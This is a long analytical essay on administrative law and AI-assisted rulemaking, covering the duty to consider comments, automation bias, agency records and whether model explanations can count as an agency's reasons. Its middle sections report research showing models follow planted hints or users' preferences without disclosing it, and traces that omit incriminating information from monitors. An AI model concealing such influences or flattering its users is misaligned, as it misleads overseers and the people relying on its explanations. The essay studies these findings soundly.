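Software might make the duty easier to enforce. Suppose a log shows that an official opened a 90-page draft two minutes before signing it. The official can't have read the draft in that time, and the log shows this without revealing what the official was thinking. If the challengers managed to obtain the log, a judge could rely on it without questioning the official.

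### Summaries, consultants and closed minds

Officials have always relied on other people to read for them. Judge McGowan (1984), writing for the D.C. Circuit, considered how far they may do so in rulemaking. The Interstate Commerce Commission had relied on a study by one of its bureaus to let trucking companies charge more for handling small packages. Shippers who faced several hundred million dollars in possible rate increases complained that the bureau had kept critical staff reviews from the commissioners.

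The court allowed commissioners to leave the detailed reading to staff if they made the final decision themselves. But commenters were entitled to have their comments reach the commissioners, at least in summary. In the passage that Ascher and Lewis quote, relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" could breach the duty to consider comments. McGowan noted that staff might distort a record through carelessness as well as bias. If so, a tenants' association would not have to prove that anyone meant a model's summary to mislead.

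The shippers lost, though. The Commission had acknowledged the criticism in the Federal Register and answered each objection in its final decision, and the court accepted those documents as proof that the commissioners knew about the criticism and had considered it. The documents would be much weaker proof if one model had written both the summary of the criticism and the answers.

The case also weakens Dooling's distinction between staff and outsiders. The bureau had hired a statistician to reanalyze the data, and the court treated such consultants as the "functional equivalent of regular staff". Agencies frequently pay contractors to read and summarize comments, as Jones and Ünel point out, and law clerks draft all or most of the opinions in some judges' chambers. Dooling can fairly reply that some of these practices are also breaches, and that the statistician analyzed data without writing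 the Commission's reasons. But her essay cites no case in which a court struck down a rule because of who drafted the preamble, so her argument is stronger as a criticism of how agencies work than as a prediction of what courts will do.

Challengers might argue that the outcome was settled in advance, by the model or by the official who prompted it. Judge Tamm set the test for such claims in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a 1980 case about whether the commission's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, could take part in a rulemaking on children's advertising. Tamm required a "clear and convincing showing" of an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the rule. As far as Ascher and Lewis know, nobody has met that test, and the Supreme Court has declined to read a general requirement of open-mindedness into the APA.

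Ascher and Lewis suggest that AI might change this, because a prompt can easily close a system's "mind." The comparison is inventive but would probably fail in court, because the test concerns the person who decides. An official who tells a model to reject every critical comment might still read the comments and change course, so the prompt would only be evidence about the official's own mind, as with a contrived reason.

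### Handing decisions to outsiders

Dooling's distinction has firmer support where an agency gives away the decision itself. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide which parts of a telephone network its owner had to share with competitors. The D.C. Circuit held that officials may normally delegate decisions to their subordinates, but not to outside bodies unless Congress has authorized it. An agency may take outsiders' advice as long as it does not rubber-stamp their decisions.

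A language model is neither a subordinate nor an institution that could hold government power, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports regulation, observes that because SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini, the government is unlikely to know fully how the model was trained. That is a good reason to test the tool, but Google still does not choose which housing rules survive.

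A court would more likely ask whether an official kept real control. The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests the standard may be lenient. A private company calculates the figures behind a charge that funds telephone and internet subsidies, and its projections take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement because the Commission stayed in charge. But choosing which regulations to repeal requires much more judgment than making financial projections under the Commission's rules, and a system that repealed regulations unless somebody objected would be much harder to defend.

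### A model as a junior employee

Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests that agencies supervise a model as they would a junior employee. The comparison is a good one in several ways. Both can research a question, draft a memo and argue the other side. Both also make mistakes and may tell the boss what the boss wants to hear. A good idea from a new hire does not legally taint a decision, and it would be strange if one from a model did.

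But a junior lawyer who drafts a repeal learns the program, remembers last year's problem with the boilers, can explain the draft to a supervisor, and has a professional license to lose. A model has no career at stake, and it has no information about last year's boilers unless somebody supplies it. Aida's point about qualms also applies here, but Ascher found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when instructed to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong. An agency can therefore get some resistance from a model, but it can also write instructions that discourage that resistance.

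The comparison with a junior employee also fails because a model writes much faster. A junior employee can't write much faster than a supervisor can read, so the supervisor has a chance of keeping up. Caputo mentions a recent EPA air quality rule that drew 700,000 comments and had a 200-page preamble. At roughly 1,000 words to a Federal Register page, an official reading 250 words a minute would need more than 13 hours to read the preamble once. A model could draft several versions in an afternoon. Ascher would therefore limit an agency's use of models to what its staff have time to check.

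Errors also spread differently when a model sorts the rules. If ten employees divide a thousand rules evenly, one employee's misunderstanding of "owner" affects about a hundred of them. A single model sorting the whole list can repeat that misunderstanding throughout, and the results will look consistent despite the error.

Ascher would also avoid using models for work that takes as long to check as to do. A lawyer can quickly check whether a rule agrees with one named case, but checking it against every relevant precedent means repeating the research. Comment summaries may also take as long to check as to write, and Ascher suggests trying the tool on old rulemakings where staff have already summarized the comments.

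### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Requiring a minimum of human involvement is useful only if the people involved notice errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. The clearest measurements of it come from medicine, where researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent among the least experienced and to only 46 percent among the most experienced.

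Language models produce a similar effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its advice. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the group with unaltered recommendations.

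Evidence from government offices is more reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received advice that conflicted with other evidence, and the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. But the civil servants took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm that wrongly flagged families for benefits fraud, which may have made them unusually wary. The result also shows only that the label "algorithm" did not make participants more trusting, not that they reviewed the advice well.

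None of these experiments involved officials deciding whether to repeal a rule. HUD's reviewers had a further reason to agree, because they had to explain any disagreement in writing. A department could test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting 50 recommendations that its lawyers know to be wrong among 1,000 rows of a spreadsheet and counting how many the reviewers find. If they found ten, the department would have little basis for telling a court that human review had made the list reliable.

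An employee who wrote the code for such a tool has given similar advice. DOGE staff asked a language model to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts that did not directly support patient care, and it apparently flagged contracts for critical safety equipment. Coglianese quotes the employee as saying afterward, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

### What twelve minutes could buy

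DOGE's plan for HUD allotted 12 minutes for handling 100,000 or more comments and gave lawyers 30 minutes for each proposed and final rule. Ascher and Lewis treat the 12 minutes as the time for reviewing a whole proposal, and they conclude that an agency working this way has "abdicated its duties to deliberate and explain". Dooling objects to the 30 minutes, but a longer period would not satisfy her, because the model would still have written the reasons.

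The trucking case complicates the matter because an official can read 3,000 words in 12 minutes, which is enough for a fair summary of the main objections to a simple rule. Agency heads may often have read no more than that. But their staff had read the comments first and could tell them if the summary was wrong.

Under the DOGE plan, nobody would have had time to do that. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 letters raise a serious point that the model's summary leaves out. Staff who read 300 letters at random would have about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100. To have a 95 percent chance, they would need to read about 3,000, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. They could do better by setting aside the form letters and starting with the ones that contain data, but that would still take longer than 12 minutes.

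Under Jones and Ünel's approach, a court would look at the final rule instead. If the preamble overlooked the serious point, the agency would probably lose, because it must answer significant comments. If the preamble happened to cover everything, the court would probably uphold the rule without learning how little time anyone had spent on it. The 12 minutes would come up only if the challengers had obtained documents that mentioned them, and a skeptical judge might well then agree with Ascher and Lewis.

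### Where the sides part

These writers disagree less than they first appear to. None defends an official who signs whatever a model produces, and all accept some use of AI for tasks such as searching or sorting. The former general counsel of DOGE has written that agencies "still need human lawyers and human policy experts", and the EPA says people supervise its comment-sorting tool throughout.

Commentators disagree about whether a repeal is lawful if it is well argued but nobody thought it through. Dooling considers such a repeal unlawful, even with careful editing. Ascher and Lewis would probably also consider it unlawful, but a serious review by staff could have fixed the problem. Jones and Ünel expect a court to uphold it. The underlying question is whether an agency must show how its staff reasoned through a problem or may rely on a justification that is plausible on its face. Ascher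 leaves that question open in *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, written with Dooling.

Ascher and Lewis have the better argument about the duty itself. The word "consideration" appears in section 553, which matters if today's judges will want a basis in the statute's text, as the law professor Adam Crews expects. The statute does not say who must write the preamble, so Dooling's broader rule would require courts to go further than they have. Jones and Ünel are probably right about what will happen in most lawsuits, because the 1941 *Morgan* decision keeps challengers from questioning the official, the one person who knows whether any consideration took place.

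## Can a model's explanation of its output count as the agency's reasons?

If challengers cannot question the official who signed a repeal, text written by a model may be the fullest account of the reasoning behind the repeal. In the invented spreadsheet row, the model recommended deleting the record-keeping rule because "the statute requires owners to maintain their units but does not require them to keep repair records." Whether that sentence can serve as the agency's reason depends on how the agency uses it.

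A model's explanation for recommending that a rule be deleted can be a report that the model compared the rule with the statute, found that the statute didn't require it, and recommended deletion for that reason. The explanation is also an argument that anyone can check by reading the statute, whatever its source. It becomes the agency's own statement if the official with power to repeal the rule adopts it in the preamble.

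### When faithfulness matters

Under *Chenery*, a court considers a model's explanation only if the official adopted it before acting. Under *State Farm*, the court then tests it as an argument. Neither step depends on faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches what actually produced the model's answer. Suppose the official reads the statute, agrees with the model, learns that inspectors never use the records the rule requires, and signs the repeal for those reasons. Researchers later discover that the model tends to recommend deleting any rule that contains the word "records". The explanation was a false account of how the model reached its answer, but the official's reasons for the repeal are as good as they were before.

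Now suppose that the official approved every row marked "delete" and had staff paste the model's explanations into the preambles. Each preamble gives a reading of the statute as the reason for the repeal, but the official acted on the label. Nobody at the agency judged the argument, so it explains the decision only if it led the model to choose that label. If it didn't, the explanation is unfaithful and the published reason played no part in the decision.

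A challenger would still have a hard case. Courts allow officials to have unstated reasons, and this official, unlike Commerce Secretary Ross, may sincerely believe the published reason. The better objection is that nobody exercised the judgment that Congress assigned to the agency. The ChatGPT rationales for ending humanities grants, which the next section covers, raise the same problem.

Jones and Ünel point out that a staff member can ask a model to justify a proposed standard but might not be able to confirm that the justification reflects how the model arrived at the standard. Researchers cannot confirm this directly either, but they have found ways to catch wrong explanations.

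### Where the explanation comes in the output

If a prompt asks for the verdict before the reasons, the reasons will tend to fit the verdict even if the verdict is wrong. Reasons written first can influence the verdict, although the model may already lean toward one before writing them. HUD withheld its prompts, so outsiders do not know which order SweetREX used.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before their visible answer. The explanation in a spreadsheet cell is then a second, usually much shorter text, and the reviewer may never see the trace.

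Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has settled on an answer before the trace begins, and the trace makes a plausible case for it | Plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it |
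| The model needs the extra computation that writing a trace allows, but the words do not describe that computation | Alter or remove parts of the trace and check whether the answers get worse |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the trace and check whether the answers get worse |

Researchers call the problem in the first row post-hoc rationalization, meaning that the model had effectively chosen its answer before it generated the reason. Lawyers use the same phrase for a reason that an agency gives only after it has acted.

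### Experiments with planted hints

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favors one option, such as a note that an expert chose C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they attributed answers to authority figures, or arranged the examples in the prompt so that the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the reason. Those models are long obsolete, and the experiment now matters mainly for its design.

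*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, applied the same design to models trained to write reasoning traces. The researchers planted six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and an answer placed in metadata. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so an official should not treat an explanation's length as evidence that it is faithful. When further training led models to use hints more often, they mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2 percent of the time.

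Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. These percentages are imprecise, because Young found that three automated ways of judging whether a trace acknowledged the hint produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

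Visible answers reveal less than traces about what influenced a model's output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 downloadable models. In 55.4 percent of them, the hint was acknowledged in the trace but not in the visible answer. In another 11.8 percent, it was acknowledged in neither. If the same is true of rule triage, a reviewer who reads only the explanation column will miss most of what the trace would have revealed. But traces can be hard to get. Davies and Bearman explain that developers are reluctant to share raw traces, partly because competitors could train their own models on them.

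The problem persists in newer models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) reports tests of 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers gave each model 60 science questions it could usually answer correctly and planted hints that pointed to wrong answers. Simple hints stated the wrong answer in a tag beside the question, while complex hints gave a rule, such as an arithmetic expression, that the model had to work out to find that answer.

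All 11 models chose the hinted wrong answers more often with simple hints than without hints, and they often did not mention the hint. The effect was largest for GPT-5.5, which followed hints without mentioning them 38 percentage points more often than its no-hint baseline. For two of the downloadable models, the difference was only 3 points. With complex hints, most models were close to their baselines. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always disclosed that it had.

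The likely explanation is that a model can't easily work out a complicated rule without writing the steps down, although the experiment can't rule out that models are less willing to follow a hint once they have to reason about it. This should make some triage errors easier to catch. If a model makes a mistake in following a long series of statutory cross-references, the trace will probably show it. But a model can follow an instruction to favor deletion without writing out any steps, so the trace may not reveal the influence of a slanted prompt.

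### What an explanation can still reveal

An explanation that omits something may still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. The study gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, short descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas. A model might decide, for example, that a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other models predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without seeing the explanation and then with it.

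The researchers' measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped slightly more than explanations a different model wrote for the same answers, by 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the model family. This suggests that a model's explanation contains a little information about its workings that an outsider could not supply.

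Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable, and only the swap showed that the model was not applying it. An agency could make the same comparison between two programs with nearly identical record-keeping rules. If the model recommends deleting one rule because no statute requires it, but recommends keeping the other when no statute requires that one either, the agency should find out what else made the difference before publishing the stated reason.

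When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the next case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in race or sex. Most of the misleading explanations therefore do not look like attempts to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. If so, an explanation given to a housing agency could be least dependable about the fact that decided the recommendation.

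A trace can also be useful to a reader who doesn't know exactly how the model works. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies. In one, a monitor could tell which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact cause. In the other, there was evidence of what was happening inside the models, but a monitor did no better than guessing the most common answer. An agency would therefore need to test whether its reviewers can use the explanations to spot errors, even if the vendor has good evidence that the explanations are faithful.

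Better models will not necessarily write more faithful explanations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace. Davies and Bearman found signs of improvement in Anthropic's own scores for its more powerful models. But no leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, so an agency cannot simply look up how faithful a model's explanations are.

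### Telling the agency what it wants to hear

A person familiar with the HUD records told FedScoop that AI tools "will sort of adopt the preferred outcome of whoever is using them". Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In Young's experiments, when a user's stated opinion influenced a model's answer, that influence was acknowledged in the reasoning trace 53.9 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of hint tested.

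Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied preferences that reach a model less directly. They asked 15 downloadable models for help with contested questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them information about the user's leanings. Each model received a plain summary of the leanings in some runs and had to infer them from emails, notes or browsing history in others. The information was either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool.

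The researchers counted only answers in which the model took a stance on a question where it had taken no firm position without the information. Between 43 and 58 percent of these answers took the user's side. Every model's trace was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the user's leaning was implied or came through a tool. The drop when it came through a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

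These were matters of opinion, and a model comparing a rule with a statute has less scope to give the answer its user wants. But several of DOGE's criteria called for opinions, such as whether a rule "unjustifiably" impedes innovation. The finding about tools is also relevant to agencies that let models search their files. A model that finds a memo about a deletion target may follow it, and its trace may not show this.

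It is less clear whether HUD's prompt favored deletion. The sentence that made deletion "the default case" was addressed to staff, and nothing HUD has released shows that the model received it. The slides in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* mention more than 8,000 words of "prompt engineering", under headings such as "Defining the Criteria for the AI to go After" and "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". These headings suggest that the prompt favored deletion, but they do not show how strongly.

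Suppose the prompt did tell the model to delete any section unless the statute clearly required it. The model might still explain its recommendation by writing that no statute requires repair records. That would be true, but it would leave out the instruction to delete sections in doubtful cases. An official who relied on the recommendation would then mistake DOGE's policy for a finding about the statute, though the omission would matter little if the official separately considered whether the records were worth keeping.

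Ascher recommends in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that agencies avoid prompts that embed a desired conclusion, ask for counterarguments first, and show reviewers the prompt along with the output. An agency could also measure how much its prompt slants the results by running 100 sections with that prompt and again with a neutral one. If the model recommended 70 deletions with the agency's prompt and 45 with the neutral one, the wording would probably account for most of the difference. The hint experiments suggest that the model's explanations for the extra deletions might not mention the wording.

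### Running the prompt again

Some differences between runs come from chance. Nobody has published how often SweetREX's verdicts on HUD's 1,083 sections changed when staff repeated a prompt. If the rate were 8 percent, a number invented for illustration, about 87 sections would get a different verdict on a second run, and chance would decide which verdict the reviewers saw. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanation can also change between runs, so each of the conflicting verdicts might come with a confident argument in its favor.

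The number of sections whose verdict depends on chance could be much larger than 87. If the model recommends deleting a section with probability *p*, two runs will differ on that section with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50 percent when *p* is 0.5 and 18 percent when *p* is 0.9. The table shows how many unstable sections would produce 87 changes if they all had the same *p* and the rest never changed. The last column shows how many of them would get the same verdict five times in a row and so look stable.

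| Chance of "delete" in each unstable section | Chance that two runs disagree | Unstable sections among the 1,083 | Unstable sections that five runs would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 173 | 11 |
| 70% | 42% | 206 | 35 |
| 90% | 18% | 481 | 284 |

Five runs would catch nearly all the sections where the model is about equally likely to give either answer, which are the ones that most need a person's attention. They would miss most of the sections where the model usually gives one answer and occasionally gives the other. Ascher suggests that agreement among several outputs should increase an agency's confidence. It should make the agency more confident that the verdict was not an accident, but not that it is correct, because a model that misreads "owner" will misread it in all five runs.

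Randomness explains only part of the problem with models' explanations. Mayne and colleagues calculated the score a perfect predictor could have achieved given two models' inconsistent answers. One model scored 35.6 percent against a maximum of 77.8 percent, and the other scored 34.9 percent against a maximum of 91 percent.

### Reversing and editing the prompt

Reversing a question can reveal a different problem: a model may answer yes to both versions, or no to both. To look for models that did this consistently, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. They put each question to a model ten times, without planting any hints.

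Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, answered in 198 of 200 runs that India's Ajay River is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning correctly that they lie in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, its explanation was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each explanation looks plausible on its own, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a bias toward "no".

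Contradictions of this kind affected 13.5 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning trace, all of which are now old models. Arcuschin and colleagues could not prove that the models chose an answer first and then justified it, because rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls. However, measurements inside some models suggested that part of the bias was present before the reasoning began.

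An agency could ask HUD's question, whether the statute requires a section, and then ask in a separate run whether it could repeal that section without violating the statute. If the model answered yes to both, the answers would contradict each other, and reviewers should set aside both explanations and read the statute. Consistent answers would be some evidence that the wording of the question had not determined the result, but they would not show that the answers were correct or that the explanations were faithful to how the model reached them.

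Researchers look for the cause of a verdict by changing one part of the prompt and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Would this change your answer?*. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30, so the misleading names almost certainly caused the mistake. The researchers also gave another AI three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none helped it predict the effect of such changes.

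Each investigation involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2. At that price, an agency could investigate 1,083 sections for roughly $1,100 to $2,200. For example, it could remove the sentence about a high threshold or replace the section's title, and see which recommendations changed. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the explanations their system writes are often partly wrong, and they rely only on the measured effects. An edit that changes nothing also proves little, because the cause may be something nobody thought to edit.

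### Ping's three requirements

Ping proposes three conditions for an agency's AI tool to satisfy the APA. Its decisions should fit the evidence, use that evidence accurately and be no more biased than a person's. Its explanations should be detailed enough for another model or a person to reproduce the results, at least in theory. They should also match the reasoning the model actually followed.

The requirement about evidence is close to what *State Farm* already demands of the agency. An agency cannot meet it just by checking the model's conclusions, because a model can reach a correct conclusion through bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces (2026)* found that correct answers to grade-school math problems often came with invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems. If HUD confirmed that no statute required a rule but published the model's faulty explanation of why, it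 could face an avoidable challenge in court.

Ping expects reproducible explanations to protect against invented facts and capricious results. They help with invented facts, since a reader who follows the explanation will look for the cited provision and fail to find it. But ten runs of the same prompt can produce ten explanations that a reader can follow, six for deletion and four against. The agency has to repeat the prompt to guard against capricious results, however detailed the explanation is.

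The requirement that explanations match the model's actual reasoning is the hardest to meet. Ping doubts that asking a model to "think step-by-step" would achieve this, and cites research finding that the technique reduces invented facts but makes the remaining ones harder to detect. Models now write out their steps without being asked, but the 2026 experiments still find gaps between those steps and the models' actual reasoning. If the APA required a faithful explanation every time an official used a model, agencies could hardly use models at all. Ping writes only that models would "ideally" be able to describe their actual steps.

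A faithful explanation is most useful when an agency relies on a model's output without checking it, such as when it tells a court that a model found no new evidence in 40,000 comments. Even then, a good test of the model's accuracy on similar comments would probably be more convincing than its explanation of how it processed them. When an official has checked the model's argument and adopted it, also requiring the explanation to be faithful adds little.

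### Officials misreport their reasons too

A defender of these tools could object that people are no better at explaining themselves, and there is good evidence for this. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by nearly four to one. When asked why, none mentioned position. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had chosen the face in that photograph.

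An official's explanation for repealing a rule may be no more accurate than a model's. They may approve deleting the record-keeping rule because it was the first row in the spreadsheet, yet sincerely remember being persuaded by the burden on small landlords.

The law does not require an agency's explanation to be a faithful account of how it reached its decision. Since the 1941 *Morgan* decision, courts have normally refused to examine how an official decided, and *Department of Commerce* allows unstated motives as long as the stated reason is not contrived. It would be odd to require a more faithful account from a model than from an official. Jones and Ünel expect courts to treat a rule written with a model's help in much the same way, by judging the reasons given in the rule itself.

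But the comparison helps only an official who adopts an argument, not one who acts on a label. The law tolerates officials' imperfect self-knowledge because Congress gave the decision to them, not to the model, and they remain answerable for the reasons they sign. An official who never considered the argument has not exercised that judgment, and the fact that people also misunderstand their own motives does not change this.

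The reasons for not questioning officials do not apply to software either. *Morgan* protects an official's deliberations as courts protect a judge's. Rerunning a prompt intrudes on nobody's deliberations, although disclosing the prompt might. Rerunning can also provide information that cross-examination cannot, because a model, unlike an official, can decide the same case again with no memory of the first decision and one sentence of the instructions removed. The agency can do this only if it kept the prompt, the materials and a record of which version it used, and if the vendor still offers that version.

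## What a court sees: the administrative record and the humanities grants case

Even if an agency keeps its prompts, the judge who reviews a repeal may never see them. Section 706 of the APA directs courts to review "the whole record", but the agency assembles that record, usually after somebody sues. An official collects the documents, lists them in an index and certifies that the file is complete. Tenants challenging the record-keeping repeal would have to start with whatever HUD put in the record. In a recent lawsuit over canceled humanities grants, the government's first file held 27 documents and did not indicate that anyone had used AI. About 3,700 more documents followed, which showed that a DOGE employee had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel.

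### What belongs in the record

The whole record means everything that the agency's decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, when they acted, including evidence against the decision. For the record-keeping repeal, that would cover the proposal, the public comments, the inspection figures and any studies that staff used, but not an analysis that HUD commissioned after the lawsuit began. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a dispute over a bank charter, the Supreme Court told judges to work from the record "already in existence" rather than build a new one in court. This follows from *Chenery*, because a court that may uphold a decision only on the agency's own grounds needs the material the agency had at the time.

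Most of the difficulty comes from the word "indirectly." Suppose the official who signed the repeal read only the preamble, which a staff lawyer had written from a model's spreadsheet. The tenants would argue that the spreadsheet reached the official indirectly. HUD would reply that the spreadsheet, a list of a thousand sections made months before anyone proposed a repeal, was only preliminary to the decision. Either argument could succeed, because courts have never defined precisely which work by lower-level staff belongs in the record.

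### The presumption that the file is complete

Judges presume that the agency compiled the record properly. This follows from the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials have done their duty unless clear evidence shows otherwise. A challenger who thinks a document is missing must give concrete reasons to believe that it exists and that the agency considered it. The tenants could not meet this standard by saying only that HUD probably used AI. They would have a stronger argument if they could point to a HUD guide that describes a spreadsheet covering every section of the regulations, and to a record index that does not list such a spreadsheet.

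Courts are stricter about evidence from outside the record. The D.C. Circuit, in *City of Dania Beach v. FAA* (2010), described three situations that may justify adding material: the agency left out documents that may have weighed against its decision, the court needs background to tell whether the agency considered the relevant factors, or the agency explained so little that the court can't review the decision. The tenants might rely on the second situation to submit an expert's test of how often the model misreads housing statutes, though a judge could easily decide that the reasons given in the preamble made the test irrelevant.

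Testimony is the hardest evidence to get. Under *Overton Park*, the Memphis highway case, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior before questioning officials about a decision they explained at the time. If the agency gave no explanation, a court may need testimony to learn its reasons, but that exception rarely applies to a rule with a preamble, because the preamble usually explains the rule.

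The requirement is somewhat circular, because the best evidence of bad faith is usually in the documents and testimony the challenger is asking for. In the census case, the Supreme Court said the trial judge had ordered discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial) too early. It let the results stand because the government had since agreed to add more than 12,000 pages to the record, and those pages justified the inquiry. But Commerce Secretary Ross never had to testify, because the Court had blocked his deposition.

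### Documents that record the agency's internal debate

Many courts also leave out deliberative documents, such as draft memos and staff recommendations written before the decision. The D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that these are not part of the record, so an agency need not list the ones it has withheld. The Ninth Circuit took a similar position in 2023. The courts reason that they review the agency's stated reasons, which makes the private debate legally irrelevant, and that staff give franker advice if they don't expect it to appear in a court filing. FOIA has a related privilege with its own rules.

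A court may make an exception and allow access to an agency's deliberations if there is a strong showing of bad faith. It may also do so if a claim depends on the government's motive, such as a claim of unconstitutional discrimination, because the plaintiff must then prove what officials intended. Some trial judges, including several in New York, have also required agencies to list deliberative documents so that the other side can contest each one.

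The table applies these rules to the record-keeping repeal and assumes that the court normally excludes deliberative documents. The last column is a prediction because the leading cases concern documents that people wrote.

| Material | How the agency would describe it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The statute and rule text given to the model | Ordinary legal sources | In the record |
| A standing prompt with criteria for judging every rule | Part of the deliberations | Uncertain, because it also resembles an instruction to staff |
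| The model's recommendation and explanation for this rule | Equivalent to a staff memo | Probably excluded |
| A model's summary of the comments, read by the official | Equivalent to a staff summary | Probably excluded, though the comments themselves are in |
| A model's analysis that the preamble cites as evidence | Support for the rule | In the record |

The last row gives agencies an incentive to hide their use of a model. An agency has to produce a model's analysis if it cites it openly, but may not have to produce anything if it copies the model's argument into the preamble without saying so.

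One early ruling suggests how a challenger might obtain a standing prompt. Massachusetts and other states, which had sued over canceled federal health research grants, asked the court to complete the record. In *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, Judge William Young (2025) granted the request on two points, the forms used for the terminations and "AI Use". He wrote of the forms that "'Guidance' is not 'deliberation.'" A prompt that sets out how a model should judge every rule is arguably guidance in the same sense. But the order is only a few lines long and gives no reasons on AI, so other judges have little to follow. Young also applied the presumption of regularity when he accepted the government's assurance that it had already searched for DOGE's input.

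### How ChatGPT sorted the humanities grants

The fullest court account of an AI-assisted government decision comes from *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The endowment (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In early April 2025, the government canceled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations sued, as did the Authors Guild and several grant recipients, and the federal district court in Manhattan combined the cases. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on May 7, 2026, and her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* describes what happened.

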